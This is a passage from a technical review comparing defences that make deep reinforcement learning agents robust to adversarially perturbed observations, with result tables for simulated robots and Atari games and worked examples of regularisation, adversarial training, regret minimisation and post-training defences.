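The walk past the bomb shows how the first two depend on each other. The critic can teach the agent to prefer a step away from the bomb, but this helps under attack only if the agent still takes that step when its observation is false. If a false observation can change the agent's step, D(π, π^wc) is large, and learning to prefer the better action does not guarantee a higher return under attack.

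These inequalities give a reason to combine the defences, but they don't show how much a combination will help. With γ = 0.99, the constant c is 20,000 times the largest worst-case advantage, so even a small distance makes the guarantee useless. The inequalities also don't explain why adding SA-Reg to RADIAL produced a gain of 3,434 on Walker2d but only 195 on Hopper. The risk that one bad step leads to a fall might explain the large gain on Walker2d, but not the small one on Hopper, which can also fall over.

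### Atari games

For Atari games, the strongest comparison on the same attacks is between regularisation methods, because ATLA and PA-ATLA have no DQN versions. Liang and colleagues trained DQN agents with three defences in 2022 and let each attack change every pixel by up to 3/255. They used a ten-step gradient attack, PA-AD and *MinBest*, which makes the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible. The table gives the lowest average score under the three attacks:

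| Game | Plain DQN | SA-Reg | RADIAL | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 0 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 4,214 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

WocaR-RL had the highest score in all four games. As with the robots, it includes a weighted form of SA-Reg, so its lead over plain SA-Reg is another point in favour of combining a smoother network with an estimate of long-term damage. The lead is small in Pong and Freeway and large in RoadRunner, but RoadRunner scores vary a lot, and RADIAL's score of 1,290 there has a standard deviation of 4,015.

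The protection is also far from complete. In Pong, the WocaR-RL agent kept almost all of its perfect score of 21 under attack. But its score fell from 31.2 to 12.3 in Freeway, and by more than 80% in RoadRunner, from 44,156 to 8,239.

The defences would have looked much more robust under the ten-step gradient attack. In RoadRunner, the WocaR-RL agent scored 38,720 under that attack, RADIAL 38,576 and SA-Reg 20,678. Under PA-AD, RADIAL fell to 1,290 and SA-Reg to 5,516, reversing their order. Liang and colleagues attribute both drops to fragile policies, which neither penalty addresses.

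Adversarial training has had no comparable test with DQN. In 2020, SA-Reg did far better in Pong than a weak form of adversarial training, in which Zhang and colleagues trained the agent against gradient attacks. Sun and colleagues built a version of PA-ATLA for A2C, a training algorithm closely related to A3C, so a learned adversary can be used when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. To compare this kind of training fairly with regularisation on Atari games, researchers would have to use the same algorithm for both.

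## Which kind of training is more stable, and what does it cost in ordinary performance?

Training with regularisation is simpler because the agent learns in an environment that doesn't change. But the published results don't show that it always produces more stable agents, or that either approach reduces ordinary return less on every robot.

### Three meanings of stability

"Stable" can mean that

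- training converges, so the agent's return levels off instead of collapsing or going round in circles;
- repeated runs agree, so training again with a different random seed gives an equally good agent;
- the finished agent earns about the same return in every episode.

A training method can produce agents whose returns are stable between episodes but differ widely between training runs. Suppose three runs produce agents with average returns of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and each agent's return varies by only about 10 between episodes. A paper that tests only the median agent would report 3,000 ± 10, which makes the method look very stable.

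The spreads that Andam and colleagues and Nakanishi and colleagues report next to their scores measure variation between episodes of one selected agent. Nakanishi and colleagues also plot learning curves that show the variation between training runs. They describe VALT's runs as at least as consistent as those of other SAC versions, particularly on Ant, but the curves only cover returns without attack.

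This table gives the average returns without attack in their PPO experiments, with the standard deviation across 20 episodes in brackets. ATLA and PA-ATLA include SA-Reg here, except ATLA on Walker2d.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5,917 (136) | 3,018 (879) | 3,895 (802) | 5,628 (440) |
| PPO with SA-Reg | 5,613 (146) | 3,617 (71) | 4,323 (6) | 5,543 (89) |
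| ATLA | 5,082 (106) | 3,484 (333) | 3,948 (84) | 5,433 (97) |
| PA-ATLA | 5,137 (65) | 2,522 (919) | 3,370 (1,169) | 5,350 (104) |

On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the SA-Reg agent was much steadier than the plain PPO agent, while the PA-ATLA agent was erratic on Hopper and Walker2d. The pattern is less clear in Andam and colleagues' rerun, which tested each defence alone. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation was 36 for SA-Reg and 794 for ATLA, but on Walker2d it was 883 for SA-Reg, 344 for ATLA and 127 for PA-ATLA. Each method was represented by one agent, so these differences may reflect the particular training run more than the method.

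### What can go wrong with a learned adversary

In ATLA, the agent and the adversary are part of each other's environment, so whenever one updates, the other's learning problem changes. Suppose the agent's value network predicts a return of 8 from some state. The adversary then improves, and the two actions available there now earn 3 and 2. Measured against the old prediction, their advantages are −5 and −6, so PPO makes whichever action the agent tried less likely. Over many samples these errors largely cancel out, but they make each update noisier. By the time the value network has adjusted, the adversary may have changed again.

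An adversary that becomes too strong too early causes a worse problem. If the robot falls whatever it does, all its actions have the same value. Their advantages are then zero, and PPO has no signal for which actions to make more likely. This may have contributed to the collapse of the early PPO agents that never learned to walk under attack.

The goal of alternating training is a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. Nakanishi and colleagues think two separate learners struggle to keep this balance. The goal with VALT's soft adversary is instead a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each side favours better choices but sometimes makes worse ones.

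VALT's adversary changes the agent's training conditions less abruptly than an ordinary adversary does. Suppose one false observation would leave the agent with a return of 3.9 and another with 4.1. An ordinary adversary always shows the first, so if a small update to the agent swaps the two values, the adversary switches completely to the second. With α = 1, VALT's adversary would show the first observation 55% of the time before the swap and 45% afterwards.

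The clearest support for this explanation comes from Walker2d, where neither VALT nor SAC with a separate adversary used SA-Reg. Without attack, plain SAC scored 5,866 and the two VALT agents scored 5,901 and 5,604, but SAC with a separate adversary scored 3,493, with a standard deviation of 1,473. The separate adversary did no such damage on the other three robots, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

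Nakanishi and colleagues combined every adversarial version of SAC with SA-Reg on Ant. SA-Reg could make training easier to balance, because the adversary has less influence over a smoother agent's actions. But their main comparison includes no Ant agent that had adversarial training but not SA-Reg, so it doesn't show how much SA-Reg helped.

### Attacks that leave enough reward to learn from

Another remedy is to adjust the strength of the attack. Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed A2P-SAC for attacks on an agent's actions. It strengthens the attacks when the agent is doing well and weakens them when training falters. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) adjust the strength separately in each state. They point out that a robot can recover from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack on a narrow bridge may make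 the task impossible.

Their rule uses three values for each state and action. Q_free is the best return possible without attack, and Q_worst is the best return possible against the strongest attack. Q_attack is the best return possible for a policy that has adapted to the attack in question. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α·[ Q_free(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

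This α is unrelated to the one in VALT. If Q_free is 10, Q_worst is 2 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 under attack. A higher α means milder attacks.

The agent can still learn to avoid danger. In the earlier example of two routes home, the route past the bomb was worth 9 without attack and −18 in the worst case, while the safer route was worth 8.1 and 7.2. If attacks lower both values as far as the rule allows, α = 0.6 gives

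Past the bomb: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−18) = −1.8

Away from the bomb: 0.6 × 8.1 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 7.74

The agent learns to take the safer route. Only with α above about 0.97 would the route past the bomb come out ahead.

The attack budget must stay moderate, though. If the strongest attack could remove all reward in every state, Q_worst would be the same for every action, and the rule would rank actions as it would without an attack. The agent could then learn to recover from false observations, but not to choose safer routes.

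Nobody can calculate the best possible returns for a large task, so the training code uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy. It trains critics to predict this copy's return for different attack sizes. At each step, it tries 40 sizes, each three quarters of the previous one, and finds the largest that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual size at random. The draws average about 22% of this limit and have a 1% chance of exceeding it. A single gradient calculation through the agent's policy and critic gives the direction of the attack, so there is no second agent to train.

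Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They trained a SAC agent for 20 million steps without attack, then for another 30 million under attack, with three runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave high returns across the range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against one fixed attack size resisted attacks of that size but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Training against random sizes gave broader protection, but the agent with α = 0.6 earned higher returns both with and without attack. In the same comparison with two other attacks, agents trained against one fixed size sometimes did slightly better than it at that size.

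This supports adjusting the attack strength, but the test was limited. The attacks used gradients or random noise, so the results don't show how the agents would perform against a learned adversary such as SA-RL. The perturbations were also smaller than the standard HalfCheetah attack allows, assuming that both studies scale the readings in the same way. The budget limited their total length to 0.3 in the rule and 0.5 for occasional stronger attacks, while the standard attack can shift each of 17 readings by 0.15, for a total length of 0.62. The test also used 50 million steps in all, compared with 1 million for VALT on the same robot.

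### When the penalty weight is wrong

Regularisation avoids these problems because there is no opponent to balance. Its main difficulty is the penalty weight λ.

Take a robot that leans to one side by an amount x and corrects itself with a motor command of k·x. A larger k means a stronger reaction. Suppose the robot needs a k of at least 4 to stay upright, and an attacker can alter the reading of x by 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.3, SA-Reg's penalty is (0.05·k)² / 0.18:

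| k | Change in the command under attack | Penalty | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.89 | Stays upright, but easy to disturb |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Stays upright, harder to disturb |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Reacts too weakly and falls without any attack |

With a very small λ, the agent has little reason to reduce k from 8, so it remains fragile. A moderate λ brings k closer to 4. If λ is too large, the agent can gain more by reducing the penalty further than by staying upright, and the robot becomes too sluggish to balance. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues' SA-PPO agent earned only 1,436 on Hopper with a weight of 1.0, less than half its usual return.

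The right weight also varies between tasks, since some require quicker reactions than others. Andam and colleagues searched weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

### The price in ordinary return

In Nakanishi and colleagues' PPO experiments, SA-Reg reduced the return without attack by 5% on HalfCheetah and 2% on Ant. It raised the return by 20% on Hopper and 11% on Walker2d, perhaps because the plain PPO agents there were erratic. On all four robots, the agent with SA-Reg alone had a higher return than the ATLA and PA-ATLA agents. Most of those agents also used SA-Reg, so the adversarial training itself seems to have lowered the return.

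With SAC, SA-Reg greatly reduced the ordinary return on HalfCheetah but changed it by no more than about 3% on the other three robots.

Andam and colleagues' comparison of single defences shows no clear winner between the families. These are the returns without attack:

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,555 | 6,129 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 3,487 | 3,114 |
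| ATLA | 5,401 | 3,261 | 6,132 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 3,106 | 5,781 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 3,317 | 6,403 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 2,600 | 4,627 |

Without attacks, ATLA earned 10% more than SA-Reg on HalfCheetah, 8% less on Hopper and the same on Walker2d. Advis earned about a quarter less than SA-Reg on Hopper and Walker2d, but kept the most return under attack on all three robots. WocaR-RL had the highest ordinary return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest return under attack. Giving up ordinary return doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since RADIAL had the lowest ordinary return on Walker2d and kept only 543 under attack.

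Andam and colleagues report that adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL on Walker2d cut the ordinary return by 25%, from 6,403 to 4,800, but raised the return under the strongest attack from 185 to 4,444. By these scores, WocaR-RL alone would have a higher average return if attacks affected fewer than about 27% of episodes. This calculation counts a robot's fall only as lost reward, which would be wrong if the robot could injure someone.

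Adding SA-Reg also lowered WocaR-RL's ordinary return by 16% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper. Adding it to RADIAL lowered the return by 17% on Hopper but raised it by 30% on HalfCheetah and 47% on Walker2d. The researchers chose the final agents mainly for their returns under attack, and other agents from the same search may have earned more without attack. These gains therefore don't establish that a second penalty improves ordinary performance.

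### Adjusting the weight during training

Andam and colleagues' RaC methods look for the policy with the highest ordinary return among those that are robust enough. In RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, which build on SA-Reg and RADIAL, the condition is

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ τ·|J(π_k)|

where π_k is the current policy and τ is the tolerance. A third version, RaC-Mono, is related to WocaR-RL and has no tolerance. It requires that the worst-case return doesn't fall from one update to the next.

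The code can't calculate the loss on the left exactly, so it estimates an upper limit, C, from the inequalities described earlier, including their large constants. After each batch of data, it updates the weight:

λ ← max( 0, λ + ν·( C − τ·|J(π_k)| ) )

Here ν controls how fast λ changes, and a cap keeps λ from growing too large.

Suppose the ordinary return is 80 and the tolerance is 20%, so the permitted loss is 16. The largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, which makes C equal to 20,000·D̄ in RaC-SA. An average KL divergence of 0.0002 means that D̄ is at most 0.01, so the code sets C to 200. With λ = 0.05 and ν = 0.0001, the new weight is

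0.05 + 0.0001 × (200 − 16) = 0.0684

If C had been 10 instead, the weight would have fallen to 0.0494.

For the policy update, the code scales the robustness gradient to the same length as the gradient for ordinary return, then multiplies it by λ. A weight of 0.0684 therefore gives robustness about 7% as much influence as ordinary return. This scaling stops the large constants from overwhelming the policy update, but they still affect λ. In the example, λ stops rising only when D̄ falls to 0.0008. At that value, a false observation could shift the earlier one-motor robot's motor command by less than 0.0005. Because this condition is so strict, λ may spend most of training at its cap and act much like a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues tried caps from 0.05 to 1.

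All three versions converged on all three robots, although they trained without the usual gradual increase in the attack budget. The table compares each version with its closest fixed-weight counterpart. The first number is the return without attack and the second is the lowest return under any attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
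| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

RaC improved both ordinary return and return under attack in three of the nine comparisons: RaC-SA and RaC-Mono on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Radial on Walker2d. On Walker2d, RaC-SA's ordinary return was 6% lower than SA-Reg's, but its return under attack was almost ten times as high.

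However, each version did worse than a fixed weight on one robot. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under attack was 886 points lower than that of RADIAL with SA-Reg, and also lower than that of RADIAL alone. On Hopper, RaC-SA was only 55 points behind SA-Reg under attack, but its ordinary return was 36% lower. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's return under attack was barely a third of that of WocaR-RL with SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues suggest that RaC-Mono's condition may be too weak. An agent whose worst-case return is already low can satisfy it by getting no worse.

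They also varied the tolerance and tested the agents with Robust Sarsa:

| Method and robot | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

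A tolerance of 20% never gave very poor results compared with 10% and 50%, but 10% did for RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, and 50% did for RaC-SA on Walker2d. If λ spent most of training at its cap, the tolerance should hardly matter. Either C came closer to the permitted loss than the example suggests, or some of these differences are due to chance in training. We can't tell which without the spread between training runs.

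The main results use the best tolerance for each method and robot, so they include some tuning. The tolerance also doesn't predict how much return the finished agent will lose. Under the strongest attack, five of the six RaC-SA and RaC-Radial agents lost more than their tolerance. RaC-SA on Hopper, for example, lost 53% with a tolerance of 20%. The exception was RaC-SA on HalfCheetah, which lost 4% with a tolerance of 50%.

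## Does the protection hold for perturbations that training did not cover?

Regularisation and adversarial training both prepare an agent for one kind of change, in which each reading or pixel moves by at most ε. A faulty sensor may be off by more than ε, and a camera that tilts or dims changes the image in ways that a small ε doesn't cover. Many attackers are also much weaker than the worst case, and an agent that always acts as if it faces the worst case may give up reward unnecessarily.

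### Larger and smaller budgets

For a fixed agent, reducing the attack budget can't lower the worst-case return, because the larger box contains every false observation in the smaller one. Increasing the budget can lower it a lot. In the earlier one-motor example, a false observation could push the command from 0.50 to 0.38. If the network responds in proportion, doubling the budget lets the command fall to 0.26, and the KL divergence rises from 0.08 to 0.32. The network may also react more sharply just outside the training box, because SA-Reg penalises only the reactions inside it.

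Andam and colleagues tested three of their defences against the Robust Sarsa attack at several perturbation budgets. The scores at the usual budgets match their main results, so the agents are presumably the same.

| Robot | Test budget | SA-Reg | RADIAL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 3,941 | 4,035 | 4,644 |
| | 0.075 | 3,909 | 4,036 | 4,575 |
| | 0.15 (as in training) | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,119 |
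| Hopper | 0.05 | 1,366 | 1,004 | 2,006 |
| | 0.075 (as in training) | 1,363 | 859 | 1,613 |
| | 0.1 | 1,079 | 820 | 1,116 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 (as in training) | 803 | 543 | 3,190 |
| | 0.075 | 410 | 542 | 1,936 |
| | 0.1 | 107 | 476 | 910 |

On Walker2d, doubling the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced SA-Reg's remaining return by 87%, Advis's by 71% and RADIAL's by 12%. RADIAL's drop was smaller because the attack at 0.05 had already reduced its ordinary return by 83%. Advis had the highest return at every budget, but on Hopper at 0.1 it led SA-Reg by only 37 points, with standard deviations above 500. The HalfCheetah tests never exceed the training budget, so they show only that the protection also works against weaker attacks.

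The scores at larger budgets are probably too favourable, because they come from a single type of attack. On Walker2d, even at a budget of 0.05, SA-Reg's return under the SA-RL attack was half its return under the Robust Sarsa attack.

Andam and colleagues didn't run these tests on ATLA or PA-ATLA. The closest evidence for adversarial training comes from Schott and colleagues, who found that agents trained against one attack size did worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. However, their study didn't involve a learned adversary.

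### Random noise: one test of both families

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) compared PA-ATLA with WocaR-RL under random noise of up to 0.15, which is the usual budget for HalfCheetah and twice the usual budget for Hopper.

| Robot | Defence | Return without noise | Return with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,564 |
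| | WocaR-RL | 3,136 | 3,242 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,414 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,993 | 4,128 |

Belaire and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects an agent only against the behaviour it trained with. However, the HalfCheetah result is hard to explain, because random noise within the training budget should do little damage, yet it reduced PA-ATLA's return by 46%. In Andam and colleagues' experiments on the same robot, the strongest of 2,328 attackers reduced their PA-ATLA agent's return by 55%.

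The noise test results don't include the spread between episodes, PA-ATLA doesn't appear in Belaire and colleagues' main experiments, and WocaR-RL isn't a pure regularisation method. The test is therefore weak evidence for comparing regularisation with adversarial training. A better test would attack ATLA, PA-ATLA, SA-Reg and RADIAL at the same perturbation budgets, set above those used in training, but neither team did this.

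### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with changes that require no knowledge of the agent's network. There were six kinds:

- a change of brightness and contrast, which multiplies every pixel by one number and adds another;
- a blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours;
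- compression artefacts like those in a low-quality JPEG;
- a rotation of between 1.4 and 5 degrees;
- a shift of one or two pixels;
- a change of perspective that moves the corners of the image by up to three pixels.

Most of these changes look minor but alter individual pixels by far more than training usually covers. If a bright object on a dark background moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge may change by more than 100 on the 0–255 brightness scale. SA-Reg agents for Atari typically train for changes of up to 1 on that scale.

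Korkmaz measures the damage as

impact = (score without change − score with change) / (score without change − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the lowest possible score. In Pong, a drop in score from 21 to 0 would be an impact of 0.5.

For agents with ordinary training, these simple changes were often as harmful as a calculated attack. A rotation of 1.4 degrees reduced the score in BankHeist to 2, while an attack that searches for the smallest change able to alter the agent's choice reduced it to 15. Korkmaz also compared the images using a measure of visual similarity that approximates human judgement. In Pong, all six changes were closer to the original image than the calculated attack was, but in BankHeist the blur was further from the original than the attack.

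Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with what the paper calls adversarially trained ones. These agents came from SA-DDQN, which adds SA-Reg's penalty to a variant of DQN, and from RADIAL. Both are regularisation defences in the sense used so far, so the findings don't apply to training against a learned adversary. The table shows the impact of each change:

| Change | BankHeist: SA-Reg | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: SA-Reg | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
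|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every change severely reduced every agent's performance. The clearest exception was the SA-Reg agent in BankHeist, where blurring had almost no effect, which favours regularisation. But the table can't show whether regularisation makes agents more fragile, because Korkmaz used settings that already made the ordinary agents fail.

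Korkmaz's claim that ordinary agents are more robust is based on a second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made the regularised agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent's. If these values are on the 0–255 scale, even the smallest is about three times a training budget of 1/255.

Korkmaz argues that calculated attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, while changes such as altered brightness affect its broad patterns, so training that protects against the first kind could leave an agent more vulnerable to the second. The paper's measurements show that the two kinds of change affect different levels of detail, but they don't prove that this is why the regularised agents failed.

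Belaire and colleagues' results look very different from Korkmaz's. They trained an attacker that shifts the image in Atari games up or down by several pixels. Under this attack, RADIAL scored 11 in Pong, compared with −21 for an ordinary DQN, and 23,119 in RoadRunner, compared with 1,193. Timing may explain the difference from Korkmaz's results, because this attacker could act only at every fifth step, while Korkmaz altered every frame. A regularised agent might recover from an occasional shift but fail under a permanent one.

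Neither study used altered images to test an agent trained against a learned adversary. There is no obvious reason to expect such an agent to do better, because ATLA's adversary also stays inside the box.

### Minimising regret

Belaire and colleagues argue that regularisation makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't limit the damage when one succeeds. They designed their own defence to limit that damage. In a simulated motorway example, attacks changed the RADIAL agent's action in only 5% of attempts, yet its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. One of their own agents changed its action in 60% of attempts and still scored 20.1.

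*Regret* is the difference between the agent's expected return without an attack and its return under attack. Minimising the largest possible regret directly would mean considering every possible adversary, so Belaire and colleagues use an approximation. If the agent sees z and takes action a, its approximate regret is

δ(z, a) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ·E[ δ(z′, a′) ]

N(z) is the set of possible true states when the agent observes z. The first two terms give the largest immediate loss that a false observation can cause, and the last term adds the expected regret from the next step onwards.

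Suppose a car measures a gap of 10 metres to the vehicle ahead, but the true gap could be 8. Keeping its speed earns a reward of 1 at 10 metres and −9 at 8, which gives an immediate regret of 10. Slowing down earns 0.8 in both cases, so the immediate regret is 0. An agent that minimises regret slows down, even though keeping its speed would earn slightly more if the reading were correct.

The PPO version, RAD-PPO, calculates advantages from regret instead of return. It trains without attacks but needs an extra network to estimate the lowest reward in N(z). On the motorway, RAD-PPO scored 20.6 against a trained attacker, compared with 2.4 for RADIAL and 6.2 for WocaR-RL. Its return without an attack was 21.0, lower than RADIAL's 28.6 and plain PPO's 22.8.

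Another weakness of the method is that its approximation compares only immediate rewards, so it can miss a false observation that does not lower the reward now but makes the robot fall later. It also provides little training signal when most actions earn the same reward. In Pong, where points are rare, the version based on DQN scored 14 under a gradient attack, while RADIAL scored the maximum of 21.

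The attacks in these tests were also weak. The motorway attackers trained for only 10,000 frames, and the walking robots faced MAD and another gradient attack, neither of which plans ahead. On Walker2d, under MAD with a budget of 0.15, three times the usual size, RAD-PPO scored 3,922 and RADIAL 3,895. In Andam and colleagues' tests, a separately trained RADIAL agent scored only 476 under Robust Sarsa with a budget of 0.1. The choice of attack can therefore matter far more than the difference between these two defences.

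### Defences that work after training

Another approach is to clean up the observations before the agent uses them. In *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried rounding the observations, replacing each with the nearest entry in a learned list, and using a network to remove the perturbation. They report that the learned list protected simulated robots against several attacks.

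Such methods don't automatically help. Suppose readings are rounded to the nearest 0.2 and an attacker can change each one by 0.05. A reading of 0.03 rounds to 0 with or without the attack. A reading of 0.09 would also round to 0, but the attacker can raise it to 0.14, which rounds to 0.2. If the readings are evenly spread, the attacker can move half of them by 0.2, an average shift of 0.1, which is twice what is possible without rounding. Rounding helps only if most readings lie away from the rounding boundaries.

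Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, keep several policies and choose among them after training. Suppose a bold policy earns 100 without an attack and 20 with one, while a cautious policy earns 70 and 60. Training for the worst case favours the cautious policy, which then loses 30 in every episode without an attack. Liu and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, adjusts its choice to the attacks it meets:

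1. It gives all policies the same weight.
2. At the start of each episode, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and uses it until the episode ends.
3. It divides the reward by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's running total. The division makes up for policies that it seldom draws.
4. It raises the weights of the policies with the highest totals, then starts the next episode.

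In a good set of policies, none is made redundant by the others. For example, a third policy that earns 80 without an attack and 35 with one would add nothing, because tossing a coin to choose between the bold and cautious policies averages 85 and 40. Liu and colleagues search for useful policies one at a time during training, and report better returns on simulated robots both with and without attacks.

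They also proved a limit on how much return the method loses by not knowing the attacks in advance. With N policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the average loss per episode compared with the best single policy in the set is at most

2H·√( N·log N / T )

With five policies, it takes about 3,200 episodes to guarantee a loss of no more than 10% of the highest possible return. Adaptation may be much faster in practice. The guarantee holds even if the attacker changes its strategy from one episode to the next, but it is only relative to the policies in the set. Liu and colleagues proved that no method can efficiently provide the same guarantee relative to every possible policy in every task. Their counterexample requires the attacker to make the agent confuse two very different states, so the result may not apply to a walking robot whose sensor readings are only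 slightly altered.

PROTECTED requires several trained policies and a reward signal after every episode, which a deployed system may not have. It also can't change policy during an episode. This may be acceptable in a game or a simulator, but a robot could be damaged before the method finds the right policy.
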